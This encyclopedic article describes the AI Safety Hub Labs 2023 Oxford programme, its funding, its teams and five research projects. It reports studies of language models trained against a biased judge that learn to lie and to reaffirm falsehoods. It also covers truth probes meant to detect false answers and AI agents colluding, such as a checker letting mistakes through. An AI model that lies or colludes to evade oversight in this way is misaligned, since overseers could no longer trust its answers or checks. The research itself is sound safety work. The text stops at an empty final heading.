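# AI Safety Hub Labs, the Oxford summer research programme of 2023

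## How the 2023 programme was organised, funded and supervised

AI Safety Hub Labs was a research programme for people starting out in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. In the summer of 2023 it had 22 participants in five teams. Each team spent 12 weeks on one project, supervised by a more senior researcher, and aimed to produce a paper. The organisation AI Safety Hub managed the programme, which has continued in London since 2024 as LASR Labs.

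AI Safety Hub, the organiser and main source on the format, described groups of three to five people working either part time or full time. In practice, every team had four or five members. Each team aimed to produce a preprint in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop paper. The organisers wrote that they had started Labs simply to get people working on AI safety, and that the quality of the research pleasantly surprised them. By November 2023, workshops had accepted papers from three teams, and the other two teams had papers under review.

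A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, or without it. It was a sensible target for 12 weeks because a team could reach it without waiting for a reviewer's decision. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, rather than in journals. Smaller specialist workshops accompany these conferences. They take shorter papers, often on unfinished work, and usually have a lower standard for acceptance. One Labs paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), by Cruz, Pona and colleagues, went to a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling.

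### The machine learning behind the projects

Three of the five projects dealt with language models. A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text and writes by repeatedly choosing a continuation. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Cruz and colleagues noted that many capable models went through pre-training and then a reinforcement learning phase, often with feedback from people or other AI systems.

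Four of the projects drew on reinforcement learning (RL), which is older and broader than its use on language models. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version. An agent in state *s* takes an action *a* and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. It chooses its actions using a policy, which gives a probability to each available action in every state. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number *R(s, a, s′)*. This is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest state, action and next state, not on anything earlier.

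The agent's total score over time is the return:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

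In Cruz and colleagues' setup, the prompt is the state, the model's response is the action, and the model is the policy. The reward comes from a second model that scores the response. If those scores are wrong, the first model will still learn to produce responses that score highly. Several of the Labs projects start from this gap between the reward and what the designers wanted.

### Grants, and a summer without pay

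Funding for the idea dates to June 2022, when the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks such as those from advanced AI, approved $60,000 for Julia Karbing. The money was for paid internships in which Oxford students would try supervised AI safety research, according to the fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report. The fund published no reasoning for this grant, but it did explain a $316,000 grant from the same month for the mentoring programme SERI MATS. When that programme began, the fund wrote, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and many of the openings were informal arrangements that sometimes started with a cold email. Karbing's internships would have met the same need on a smaller scale.

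Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended two grants totalling $203,959 to start AI Safety Hub. The grants covered initial development costs and the hiring of several contractors for AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy described AI Safety Hub as a new organisation for movement building in AI safety, directed by Karbing, an Open Philanthropy Century Fellow.

Open Philanthropy recommended a third grant, this one directly for the programme. It was £37,359 (about $47,359 at the time) for "Safety Labs", which would match students with mentors while they worked on research questions. Open Philanthropy gave no date for the grant, saying only that it followed support from September 2022, presumably the two founding grants, so it is unclear whether the money was meant for the 2023 round.

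OxAI Safety Hub, an Oxford student group with a very similar name, is distinct from AI Safety Hub Labs. Open Philanthropy supported the group separately through a grant of £10,540 to Catherine Brewer.

Despite the grants, participants in the 2023 round were unpaid. AI Safety Hub attributed this to funding constraints, which is plausible. The entire Safety Labs grant, split among 22 people, would have come to about £1,700 each for the summer. By comparison, in November 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Felix Hofstätter, who later joined one of the teams, $25,383 for six months of research. At that rate, paying 22 people for 12 full-time weeks would have cost around $258,000, more than both founding grants together, and those grants also had to pay for setting up an organisation.

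Someone with savings, family support or an existing studentship can give up a summer to unpaid work much more easily than someone who has to cover rent. The part-time option must have helped, since it left room for a job, but AI Safety Hub did not report how many people used it. The 2023 terms fell far short of what some funders thought necessary. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers commonly aimed to pay new and unproven grantees roughly 70% of what they would earn in industry, and Caleb Parikh, who directed EA Funds, expected lower offers to push some researchers into better-paid private jobs. If he was right, offering no stipend should have an even stronger effect.

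At least one participant had outside funding. In a post on their results, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) thanked the Long-Term Future Fund for supporting Hofstätter during part of the programme. This support may have come from the November 2022 award. A six-month stipend starting then would have ended around May 2023, so either the stipend started later or there was a second one.

### Oxford, and an earlier round

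The evidence that Labs was an Oxford programme is good but indirect. The 2022 internship money was for Oxford students. Subramani and colleagues gave Oxford affiliations for the supervisor Joar Skalse, the team manager Charlie Griffin and the participant Max Heitmann. But the same author list puts Rohan Subramani at Columbia University in New York, and another supervisor, Francis Rhys Ward, was doing a PhD in London. The organisers named no location in their summary of the projects, and it is not clear whether the teams worked together in Oxford all summer or did some of the work remotely.

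The programme almost certainly ran a round before 2023. In its call for applicants, LASR Labs (2024) referred to "previous rounds" in the plural and listed their topics. Most of the topics match the 2023 projects, but no 2023 team worked on one of them, concept extrapolation, which is the problem of how an AI system should extend a concept it learned in training to situations that the training data left ambiguous.

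The summer of 2022 is the most likely date, given the timing of the internship grant. But the student group OxAI Safety Hub also ran supervised research projects in 2022 and also used the name "Labs". The group estimated that these projects took about an hour a week of an expert's time, which is a large part of their appeal if willing mentors are scarce. Skalse mentored one of the group's projects, which became *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023), a paper on what happens when an RL system optimises an imperfect stand-in for its real goal. Skalse and Griffin were both co-authors.

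The two efforts shared people, a name and a method. It is unclear whether the paid internships and the student group's projects were one programme or two related ones, and how many people took part. If Karbing's grant did pay for internships in 2022, the participants in summer 2023, who were unpaid, had worse terms.

### The five teams and their supervisors

The organisers' summary gives the following teams.

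| Subject | Supervisor | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in language models | Francis Rhys Ward | Harriet Wood, Felix Hofstätter, Oliver Jaffe, Louis Thomson, Patrik Bartak |
| Collusion between learning agents | Lewis Hammond | Sam Deverett, Jack Foxabbott, Kaspar Senft, Sam Dower |
| Contrast Consistent Search, a method for reading off from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true | Nandi Schoots | Ian Fan, Hugo Fry, Seamus Fallows, Jamie Wright |
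| Ways of formalising a task in RL | Joar Skalse | Rohan Subramani, Marcus Williams, Max Heitmann, Halfdan Holm |
| Which features language models come to rely on in RL fine-tuning | Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | Diogo Cruz, Edoardo Pona, Alex Holness-Tofts, Victor Abia, Elias Schmied |

The deception team also had help from Sam Brown, who was not a Labs participant.

The "more senior" researcher could be a doctoral student, as Ward was at Imperial College London. The Long-Term Future Fund had made two grants towards Ward's PhD, $6,350 in June 2022 and $2,305 in January 2023, for technical research and community building. Ward had already worked with colleagues on a formal definition of deception by AI agents, and the Labs team set out to apply it to language models.

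Skalse was also a doctoral student, in computer science at Oxford under Alessandro Abate, with funding from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. According to AIhub's *Joar Skalse* profile, his main subject was reward learning, especially inverse reinforcement learning. Reward learning means working out a reward function from data instead of writing it by hand, and inverse reinforcement learning infers it from an agent's behaviour. The usual methods rely on the assumption that a Markov reward can capture the goal, and Skalse's team examined how much such a reward fails to capture.

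AI Safety Hub listed the supervisors without their posts, so the projects are a better guide to the other three. Hammond's team used game theory to study how several learning agents might come to benefit jointly at the expense of others. Schoots supervised work on the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Cirstea supervised a project on what kind of policy RL fine-tuning tends to produce from a given pre-trained model, motivated by the concern that the policy might be deceptive. Cruz and colleagues gave "AI Safety Hub Labs" as the only affiliation for every author of their paper, including Cirstea.

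Participants had some choice of project. LASR Labs wrote in 2024 that everyone in the previous year's round had joined one of their top-rated projects. This suggests that applicants or participants scored a list of proposals before the organisers formed the teams, but LASR Labs did not say how long the list was or how many projects counted as top-rated. With five teams, placing everyone in one of their top three projects would be a much weaker result than giving everyone their first choice.

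Griffin, who had his own Oxford computer science affiliation, worked between the supervisors and AI Safety Hub. Hofstätter and colleagues thanked him for facilitating their team meetings, managing their work and contributing ideas, and separately thanked AI Safety Hub for logistics and infrastructure. On that team at least, Griffin managed the project while Ward supervised. This arrangement would suit supervisors with little time, though how many hours any of them gave in 2023 is unknown.

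Besides scheduling, Griffin co-authored the papers from Skalse's and Cirstea's teams. He also posted the organisers' summary of all five projects on 8 November 2023, according to GreaterWrong's *Charlie Griffin* page. Labs could not pay its participants, but the Long-Term Future Fund may have paid for some of the programme's management. In January 2023 it had awarded Griffin $35,000 for eight months of alignment work, including assisting academics. The fund did not mention Labs in its description of the grant, but if the eight months began straight away, they would have lasted until about the end of the summer.

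## Two projects on lying and hidden knowledge in language models

A language model may write a false sentence because it never learned the right answer, or because training rewarded false answers it could have avoided. The sentence looks the same either way, and two Labs teams worked on telling such cases apart. Ward's team compared a model's answers across different situations, without looking inside the model. Schoots's team studied a method that reads a model's internal activations.

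### Belief and lying, defined by behaviour

Ward's team published its results in a November 2023 post, *Tall Tales at Different Scales*. The team took its definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper by Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023) at the main NeurIPS conference. Under this definition, an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe.

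Applying this to a language model requires knowing what the model believes, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore defined belief through behaviour. A model's *stated belief* is its answer to a direct question. This is a poor guide if the model has an incentive to answer falsely, so the team also used *revealed belief*, which they inferred from a choice the model made. In one scenario, the model is helping a man whose doctor wants him to eat more potassium, and it can suggest a banana or an apple. If it suggests the banana, its revealed belief is that bananas contain more potassium.

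The third notion is *accepted belief*. A model accepts a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the opposite. The team applied this to questions about a short passage of text, which served as the observation.

On this account, a model lies when its stated belief is false and conflicts with its revealed or accepted belief. Deception also requires intent.

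To look for an accepted belief, the team changed the passage and checked whether the answer changed with it. For the proposition that apples are high in potassium, there are four possible results:

| Answer when the passage says "high" | Answer when the passage says "low" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Honest: stated and accepted beliefs agree |
| High | High | Behaviour does not identify the accepted belief |
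| Low | Low | Behaviour does not identify the accepted belief |
| Low | High | Lying: stated and accepted beliefs disagree |

The bottom row counts as lying because a model can contradict the passage both times only if its answer depends on the passage.

The team illustrated that row with a version of GPT-3.5 it had trained on false answers about fruit. When the passage said apples are low in potassium, the model answered that they are known for high potassium. When the passage said they are high in potassium, the model answered that they are not a good source.

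This example is flawed because the question changed along with the passage. The model was first asked whether apples have high potassium, and then whether they have low potassium. Its second answer began with "No", which taken literally agrees with the passage, and only the rest of the sentence contradicted the passage. A better test would keep the question the same.

A more basic difficulty is that the bottom row would also include things that don't lie, such as a thermometer with its scale printed upside down, whose readings are wrong but change reliably with the temperature. A model that has learned to give the opposite of the passage whenever the topic is fruit may be more like that thermometer than like a person who lies.

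### Consistency across questions

It makes more sense to speak of a model's beliefs if the model gives the same answer whenever the same fact comes up. Hofstätter and colleagues used this consistency as a proxy for how agentic a model is. They tested stated beliefs with PARAREL, an existing dataset of paraphrased questions. To test revealed beliefs, they built their own dataset, Scenarios, from choices like the one between the banana and the apple.

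The original GPT-3 did no better than chance, with consistency below 10% on PARAREL and around 50% on Scenarios. Versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions reached up to 75% on PARAREL and 80% on Scenarios. Larger models also became more consistent when the team used more computation per answer, by giving them worked examples, asking them to reason step by step, and taking the most common of five answers. With these techniques, GPT-4 rose above 90% on both datasets.

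The team called the results preliminary, and the samples were small: ten questions from PARAREL, and twelve propositions with ten scenarios each. The trend also had exceptions, such as an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 beating GPT-4 on PARAREL. The team suspected that small models did badly simply because they did not know the answers. If so, the test partly measures knowledge, which a model can have without agency, so a higher score is weak evidence of agency.

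Two of the participants, Thomson and Bartak, later joined Ward on a paper that tested beliefs differently. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checked whether a model that agrees that birds have wings, and that a blackbird is a bird, also agrees that blackbirds have wings. Larger models were somewhat more coherent within some model families, but there was no clear overall trend. The most coherent model, Claude Instant 1.2, was not the largest in its family. The link between size and stable beliefs therefore looks less certain than it did in the 2023 post.

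### Training against a biased judge

In its main experiment, the team studied how a model might learn to lie. If human raters make mistakes that follow a pattern, training on their ratings will reward false answers that fit the pattern.

To imitate this, the team used GPT-4 to add questions about fruit to MultiRC, a dataset of short passages with questions and answers. Fruit was a convenient subject because MultiRC contained almost nothing about it and models mostly learn true information about it in pre-training. The team then fine-tuned two copies of Meta's language model Llama2-7B to judge whether answers were true. One copy learned from correct labels. For the other, the team flipped the labels on every fruit question, so it learned to mark false answers about fruit as true.

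Next, the team trained models to give answers that the biased judge would rate as true. In reinforcement learning, the reward was the probability the judge assigned to the answer being true. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated answers the judge had marked as true. The team trained each model on about 2,600 examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were about fruit. The test set had about 2,800 questions, half of them about fruit, and the team used the unbiased judge's verdicts to measure truthfulness.

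Larger models were better at giving false answers only to questions about fruit, where the judge would reward them. They also needed fewer fruit questions in training to learn this. GPT-3.5 did about as well with 25% fruit questions as with 75%, while the much smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B, trained with reinforcement learning, did far better with 75% than with 25%. Models trained only on fruit questions also gave false answers on other subjects, because their training never rewarded a true answer.

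The team also asked each model whether it was sure and forced it to reply yes or no. Small models answered more or less at random. GPT-3.5 without any fruit training tended to correct its false answers and confirm its true ones. After training only on fruit, it did the reverse, though the team had never trained it to defend its answers. The claim that larger models reaffirm falsehoods more often therefore depends heavily on the GPT-3.5 results.

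A prompt containing two correctly answered questions, neither about fruit, raised the truthfulness of the Llama2-7B model trained only on fruit questions from 14.83% to 47.65%. For GPT-3.5 the rise was smaller, from 13.32% to 26.55%. Since two examples on other topics restored so many true answers, training had probably changed which answers the models gave more than it had erased their ability to find the right ones, which fits lying better than ignorance.

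Some of the measurements were rough. The team found that many of its first test questions closely resembled training questions, so it built a new test set and repeated the evaluation. One team member then checked 100 generated examples with true answers and 100 with false ones. The passage unambiguously answered the question in only 83% of the examples with false answers. Since the unbiased judge was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, some of its verdicts must have been wrong.

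### From lying to deception

These figures measure falsehood. To show that the models were lying, the team also had to show that the models did not believe what they wrote, and it checked this only qualitatively. The post describes many cases where a model kept contradicting a passage as the passage changed, but gives no rate.

Revealed beliefs, the fallback where the passage made no difference, gave mixed results. One trained version of GPT-3.5 answered that bananas are green whether they were yellow or green in the passage. Given two scenarios that called for something yellow, it picked an apple in one, as if bananas were not yellow, and a banana in the other. This inconsistency counts against the team's argument that a larger model's beliefs stay stable across scenarios, and that a scenario can therefore show what the model believes when it answers a question.

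The team acknowledged that its case for intent was weaker still, so the post's main claim was that models learn to lie, not that they learn to deceive. The team argued informally that the models had been trained towards being rated truthful, and so intended to be rated truthful. This argument has some force for reinforcement learning, where the judge's rating was the reward, but much less for supervised fine-tuning, where a model only copies the answers it sees. The striking GPT-3.5 examples presumably came from supervised fine-tuning, since the post describes reinforcement learning only for openly available models.

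Ward, Yang and colleagues supplied the missing test of intent in 2024. Roughly, a model intends an outcome if it changes its response once that outcome is guaranteed. For example, if a model suggests a painkiller for a headache but suggests something else when told the user has already taken one, it intended the user to take a painkiller. By this test, several large models consistently intended to be helpful, and none consistently intended to reach a goal by unethical means. The paper did not apply the test to the fruit models. One could do so by guaranteeing the model a good rating and seeing whether it switched to true answers.

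In November 2023 AI Safety Hub listed the deception paper as under review. It does not seem to have appeared at a conference or in a journal since. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 survey of persuasion and deception by language models, cited it without a venue. Some of the work may have carried over into the paper on character traits, which credits Thomson and Bartak with early experiments on beliefs but omits the results.

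Later researchers have questioned the approach itself. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argued that the main bottleneck in research on AI deception is designing good test cases. Researchers have to make claims about a model's beliefs and goals to separate strategic deception from simpler behaviour. Smith and Chughtai thought this was difficult at best, and that for current models there might be no right answer. In a draft paper, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) similarly objected that behavioural definitions do not consistently distinguish deception from mere error, as in the case of the upside-down thermometer.

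The scaling trend has not held up as a general rule either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on harmless prompts with no instruction to lie. Among open models, deception scores tended to fall as models grew, although size accounted for only about a third of the variation. This does not contradict the fruit experiment, in which training rewarded false answers, because a larger model may be quicker to exploit a bad judge and still be more honest without such training.

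### Looking for truth in the activations

If a model's activations encode whether a sentence is true, researchers could compare them with what the model writes. Researchers usually train a probe for this on sentences with known truth values, which works badly for questions that people cannot answer or answer wrongly. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids labels by using the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

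The method starts with a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." The language model processes both versions, and the researcher records the activations of one layer for each, written φ⁺ and φ⁻. The researcher then normalises the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights θ, adds a constant, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. This gives p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss small, on average over all pairs:

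(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is small when at least one of the numbers is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe could make the first term 0 by always answering 0.5, but its loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so training pushes it towards a definite answer.

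Burns and colleagues found that CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Schoots's team wanted to know why it worked. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out that CCS's final answer depends only on whether p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which depends only on φ⁺ − φ⁻, the displacement from the "no" activations to the "yes" activations. True and false sentences therefore need not form two separate clusters.

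The team also advised against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, a probe's outputs were confident for one part of a model, where it was right 52% of the time, and much less confident for another part, where it was right 98% of the time.

### The Midpoint-Displacement loss

Fry and colleagues suspected that CCS was in effect balancing two simpler quantities, and they wrote a loss that does so openly. Let θ have length 1, and let *a* and *b* be the positions of φ⁺ and φ⁻ along the direction of θ. Then σ_d² is the average of (*a* − *b*)² over all pairs, which measures how far apart the two versions lie. The average of (*a* + *b*)² is σ_m², which measures how far their midpoint lies from zero. The Midpoint-Displacement (MD) loss is

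L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A low loss requires pairs that lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. With λ = 0.5, a pair at 3 and −3 contributes −18, and a pair at 5 and 4 contributes +40. CCS should have a similar preference because of the squashing step. If both positions are far above zero, both outputs come out near 1 and the probe can hardly tell them apart.

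The team tested this on five datasets and three models. One model, UnifiedQA, has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that writes the answer, and the team tested each separately. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Way of finding the direction | Average accuracy | Similarity to CCS |
|---|---|---|
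| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 (between separate runs) |
| MD, with λ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| MD, with λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| Training on labels | 86.7% | 0.36 |

Random directions score above 50% because the team used labels to decide which side of each direction meant "yes", picking whichever scored higher.

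A similarity of 0.63 is high for directions in a space with around a thousand dimensions, especially since separate CCS runs had a similarity of only 0.78 to each other. The MD loss therefore seems to capture much of what CCS is doing. But the comparison with other losses was uneven, because the team chose λ in this version to match CCS, but tuned two rival losses for accuracy and then noted that they did not resemble CCS.

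The accuracy result needs more caution. The paper's abstract states it without qualification, but the introduction says the team "tentatively" showed it. The team chose λ by checking accuracy against labels, which gives up the main advantage of CCS, that it doesn't need labels. The team acknowledged this and suggested looking for a way to set λ without labels.

In the detailed results, four of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations accounted for almost all of the MD loss's net gain over CCS. In those four, the best λ was 0 or about 0.1. At λ = 0 the MD loss only rewards displacement, which makes it essentially the same as PCA, a standard method that finds the direction in which the displacements vary most. PCA needs no labels, and in all four cases it came within about two points of the MD loss. But PCA did much worse than CCS on UnifiedQA's decoder, at 75.3% against 83.1%. The MD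 loss had a higher average than either method largely because λ was chosen using labels, so it could behave like PCA where that worked better and like CCS elsewhere.

Fry and colleagues concluded that the exact loss matters less than the contrast pairs. Their paper appeared at the same NeurIPS workshop as Cruz and colleagues' paper. The team also published a post, *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting* (2023), on small additions to a prompt that make a model's answers much less accurate. The probes usually lost accuracy too, but less than the models did. In UnifiedQA, the probe stayed accurate enough that the team thought it might be usable for detecting false answers.

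### What CCS probes pick up

That hope depends on the probe tracking the model's knowledge, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind soon gave reasons to doubt that it does. They found that CCS seems to pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and proved that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy its loss. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" whenever the question mentions a cat, and the reverse whenever it does not. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe only detects whether the question mentions a cat. The researchers had been keen to use CCS, but became more than 95% confident that it was unlikely to be directly helpful for making AI systems safe. They were 70% confident of the same for other unsupervised methods based on consistency.

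In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) returned to the question Schoots's team had asked about how CCS works. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with nine datasets, using 30 random starting points for each. On some datasets the result depended heavily on the starting point, and on one of these accuracy averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 16 points. They then removed each half of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% with only the term that makes the two outputs add up to 1, but stayed between 81% and 100% with only the term that pushes towards definite answers.

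So the logical rule that gave CCS its name is surprisingly ineffective on its own. Schouten and Bloem attribute this to directions along which the activations barely vary, which pass the consistency test trivially because every output is near 0.5. In their version, the sum of the two positions should be small relative to how much the activations vary along the direction. This is close to the balance in the MD loss, and they took the term "displacement" from Fry and colleagues. The method reduces to a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution, so it needs no random starting point, and its accuracy was similar to that of CCS.

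They also traced the unreliable results to the data. CCS failed on datasets whose contrast pairs did not isolate a single feature, and a better loss function cannot fix this problem.

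## Three projects on reinforcement learning

Ward's team trained models against a judge that scored some answers wrongly. The other three Labs teams worked on problems that can arise even with a reliable judge. A designer may be unable to express the goal as a reward. An agent may do well on its reward in a way that harms someone else, or it may learn to follow a cue that only happens to match the goal in training.

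### What a reward can express

Suppose a security guard robot has a single state and two actions, *a* (check the front door) and *b* (check the back door). Its policy is then just one number, the probability *q* of choosing *a* at each step. If a Markov reward pays *r*ₐ for *a* and *r*ᵦ for *b*, the expected return is

J(q) = (q rₐ + (1 − q) rᵦ) / (1 − γ)

The return is a straight line in *q*, so its value at *q* = 0.5 is always halfway between its values at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1. Therefore, no choice of rewards can rank the unpredictable guard above both of the predictable ones.

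Adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is, solves the problem. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and a fully predictable choice has 0. If the designer sets both rewards to zero and adds a bonus of 1 per bit, then with γ = 0.9 the policy q = 0.5 scores 10 and the two predictable policies score 0.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of writing down a goal, which they called formalisms. In a given environment, each objective ranks all the policies, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. The team compared whole rankings, not just the top policy, because training often fails to find the best policy, and a correct ranking still helps select the better of the imperfect ones.

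There are 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, counting each paired with itself, and the team settled every one. Five of the formalisms can each express a task that the other four cannot:

| Formalism | Score it gives a policy |
|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole run is true, such as "the agent eventually presses the button" |
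| Reward machine | Expected return, where the reward rule can change with what has happened so far |
| Regularised RL | Expected return minus a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities (an entropy bonus is one case) |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any chosen function of the expected return, such as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise |

Temporary events don't affect limit average reward. A robot that drives through a flower bed on its way to the charger scores the same as one that goes around, as long as both then stay at the charger forever. In linear temporal logic, a statement about a run is either true or false, so if nothing is random, the formalism cannot rank gold above silver above bronze.

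Reward machines and ordinary Markov rewards have a different weakness, because a tiny change in the policy can only change the score by a tiny amount. If the goal is to eventually press a button, an agent that presses it with probability 0.001 at each step will almost surely succeed, so it scores 1 in temporal logic, while an agent that never presses it scores 0. A discounted reward cannot reproduce that jump from 0 to 1.

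AI Safety Hub wrote in its summary that the team had organised the 17 formalisms into a "total preorder" by expressivity. This would mean that, of any two formalisms, at least one can express everything the other can, which the result about the five rules out. The paper calls the arrangement just a "preorder". The phrase "total preorder" may come from the paper's definition of an objective, which gives a total preorder of policies.

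Some formalisms can express everything that a large group of others can, but nobody knows how to optimise them well. One version of multi-objective RL reaches its full expressive power only with a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 100,000 reward functions for 100 states and 10 actions. The team suspected that none of the formalisms at the top of its diagram is tractable in general.

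It is also unclear whether anybody should want the tasks that a reward leaves out. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences between gambles over a finite set of outcomes follow the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms of rationality. One of the team's examples is the goal of making something happen with at least a certain probability, with no preference for a higher one. No function that scores complete runs can express this goal through its expected value, so the goal must break one of the axioms. The team left open whether such goals are reasonable. People do set targets like "at least 99% of parcels must arrive", but often as a rough substitute for wanting as many as possible to arrive.

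The guard's goal does not have this problem, because a preference for variety can be a preference about complete runs. A reward machine could store the last door and give a reward of 1 whenever the guard switches. The chance of a switch is 2q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5.

This fix depends on the paper's restriction to stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state and not on the history. A guard that could remember its last action would alternate between the doors, collecting more reward while being completely predictable. Many, but not all, of the team's results carry over to policies with memory.

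The comparison also counts only exact expression, so a Markov reward that gets a ranking almost right fails the test, just like one that gets it backwards, although the first might be good enough in practice. The paper was still under review in November 2023.

### Collusion between learning agents

When several agents learn at once, the group can do harm even when each agent successfully pursues its own reward. AI Safety Hub noted that many proposals for making AI safer involve more than one agent, and that these proposals could fail if the agents learned to collude. For example, if one system checks another's work, both might score well when the checker lets mistakes through.

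*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion for partially observable stochastic games, in which several agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the state. Their actions jointly influence the next state and each agent's rewards.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, explain that Hammond's team defined collusion only by whether it benefits its members at the expense of others. The team dropped the usual idea of a secret, intentional agreement because collusion does the same harm whether or not it is secret, and because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

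What remains is a comparison between two joint policies, π and π′, each of which specifies how every agent behaves. The second is *weakly collusive* relative to the first if:

- every member of a group of at least two colluders has a higher expected return under π′, and
- every member of a separate group of at least one victim has a lower expected return under π′.

It is *strongly collusive* if both joint policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone.

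Whether behaviour counts as weak collusion depends heavily on the choice of π. If one agent has been exploiting two others and they find a way to resist, the two gain and the exploiter loses, so the definition counts their resistance as weak collusion. Any loss, however small, is enough to make an agent a victim.

The team then looked for ways to change a game to make collusion less likely. According to AI Safety Hub, the team proposed three mechanisms that provably reduce collusion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and supported the proofs with experiments on Q-learning agents. The NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security accepted the paper as a spotlight.

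An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how changing the payoffs can work. Two firms repeatedly choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns 3 at their customers' expense. If both choose low, each earns 1. If only one chooses low, it takes most of the market and earns 5, while the other earns 0. In a single round, a firm earns more by choosing the low price, whatever the other firm does.

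Over many rounds, the firms can keep prices high with a threat. Each one charges the high price until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. A firm that never cuts earns 3/(1 − γ). A firm that cuts now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The threat works if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. Suppose a regulator now adds a bonus of 2 for a firm that undercuts the other, raising the 5 to 7. The threat then works only if γ is at least 2/3, or about 0.67. Firms with a discount factor of 0.6 could keep prices high before the change but not after it, at least with this threat.

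However, the bonus could also lead the firms to take turns undercutting each other, earning 7 and 0 in alternate rounds. They would then average 3.5 per round, more than the 3 they earned from high prices. The same threat of permanent low prices can sustain this arrangement whenever γ is at least 1/6. Customers might be fine, since one firm always charges the low price, but the arrangement would hurt whoever pays the bonus.

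Q-learning agents can learn to collude without working out these inequalities. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every reward. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that Q-learners trained by self-play learn to cooperate under broad conditions. They learn a policy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats the last move if it went well and switches if it did not.

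*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) targets the threat of punishment that sustains collusion. If Q-learning cannot settle on policies that use this threat, third parties end up no worse off than in the one-round Nash equilibrium, provided the learning converges. The baseline is therefore always that equilibrium, which in the example above is the outcome where both firms charge the low price.

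#### Language model agents

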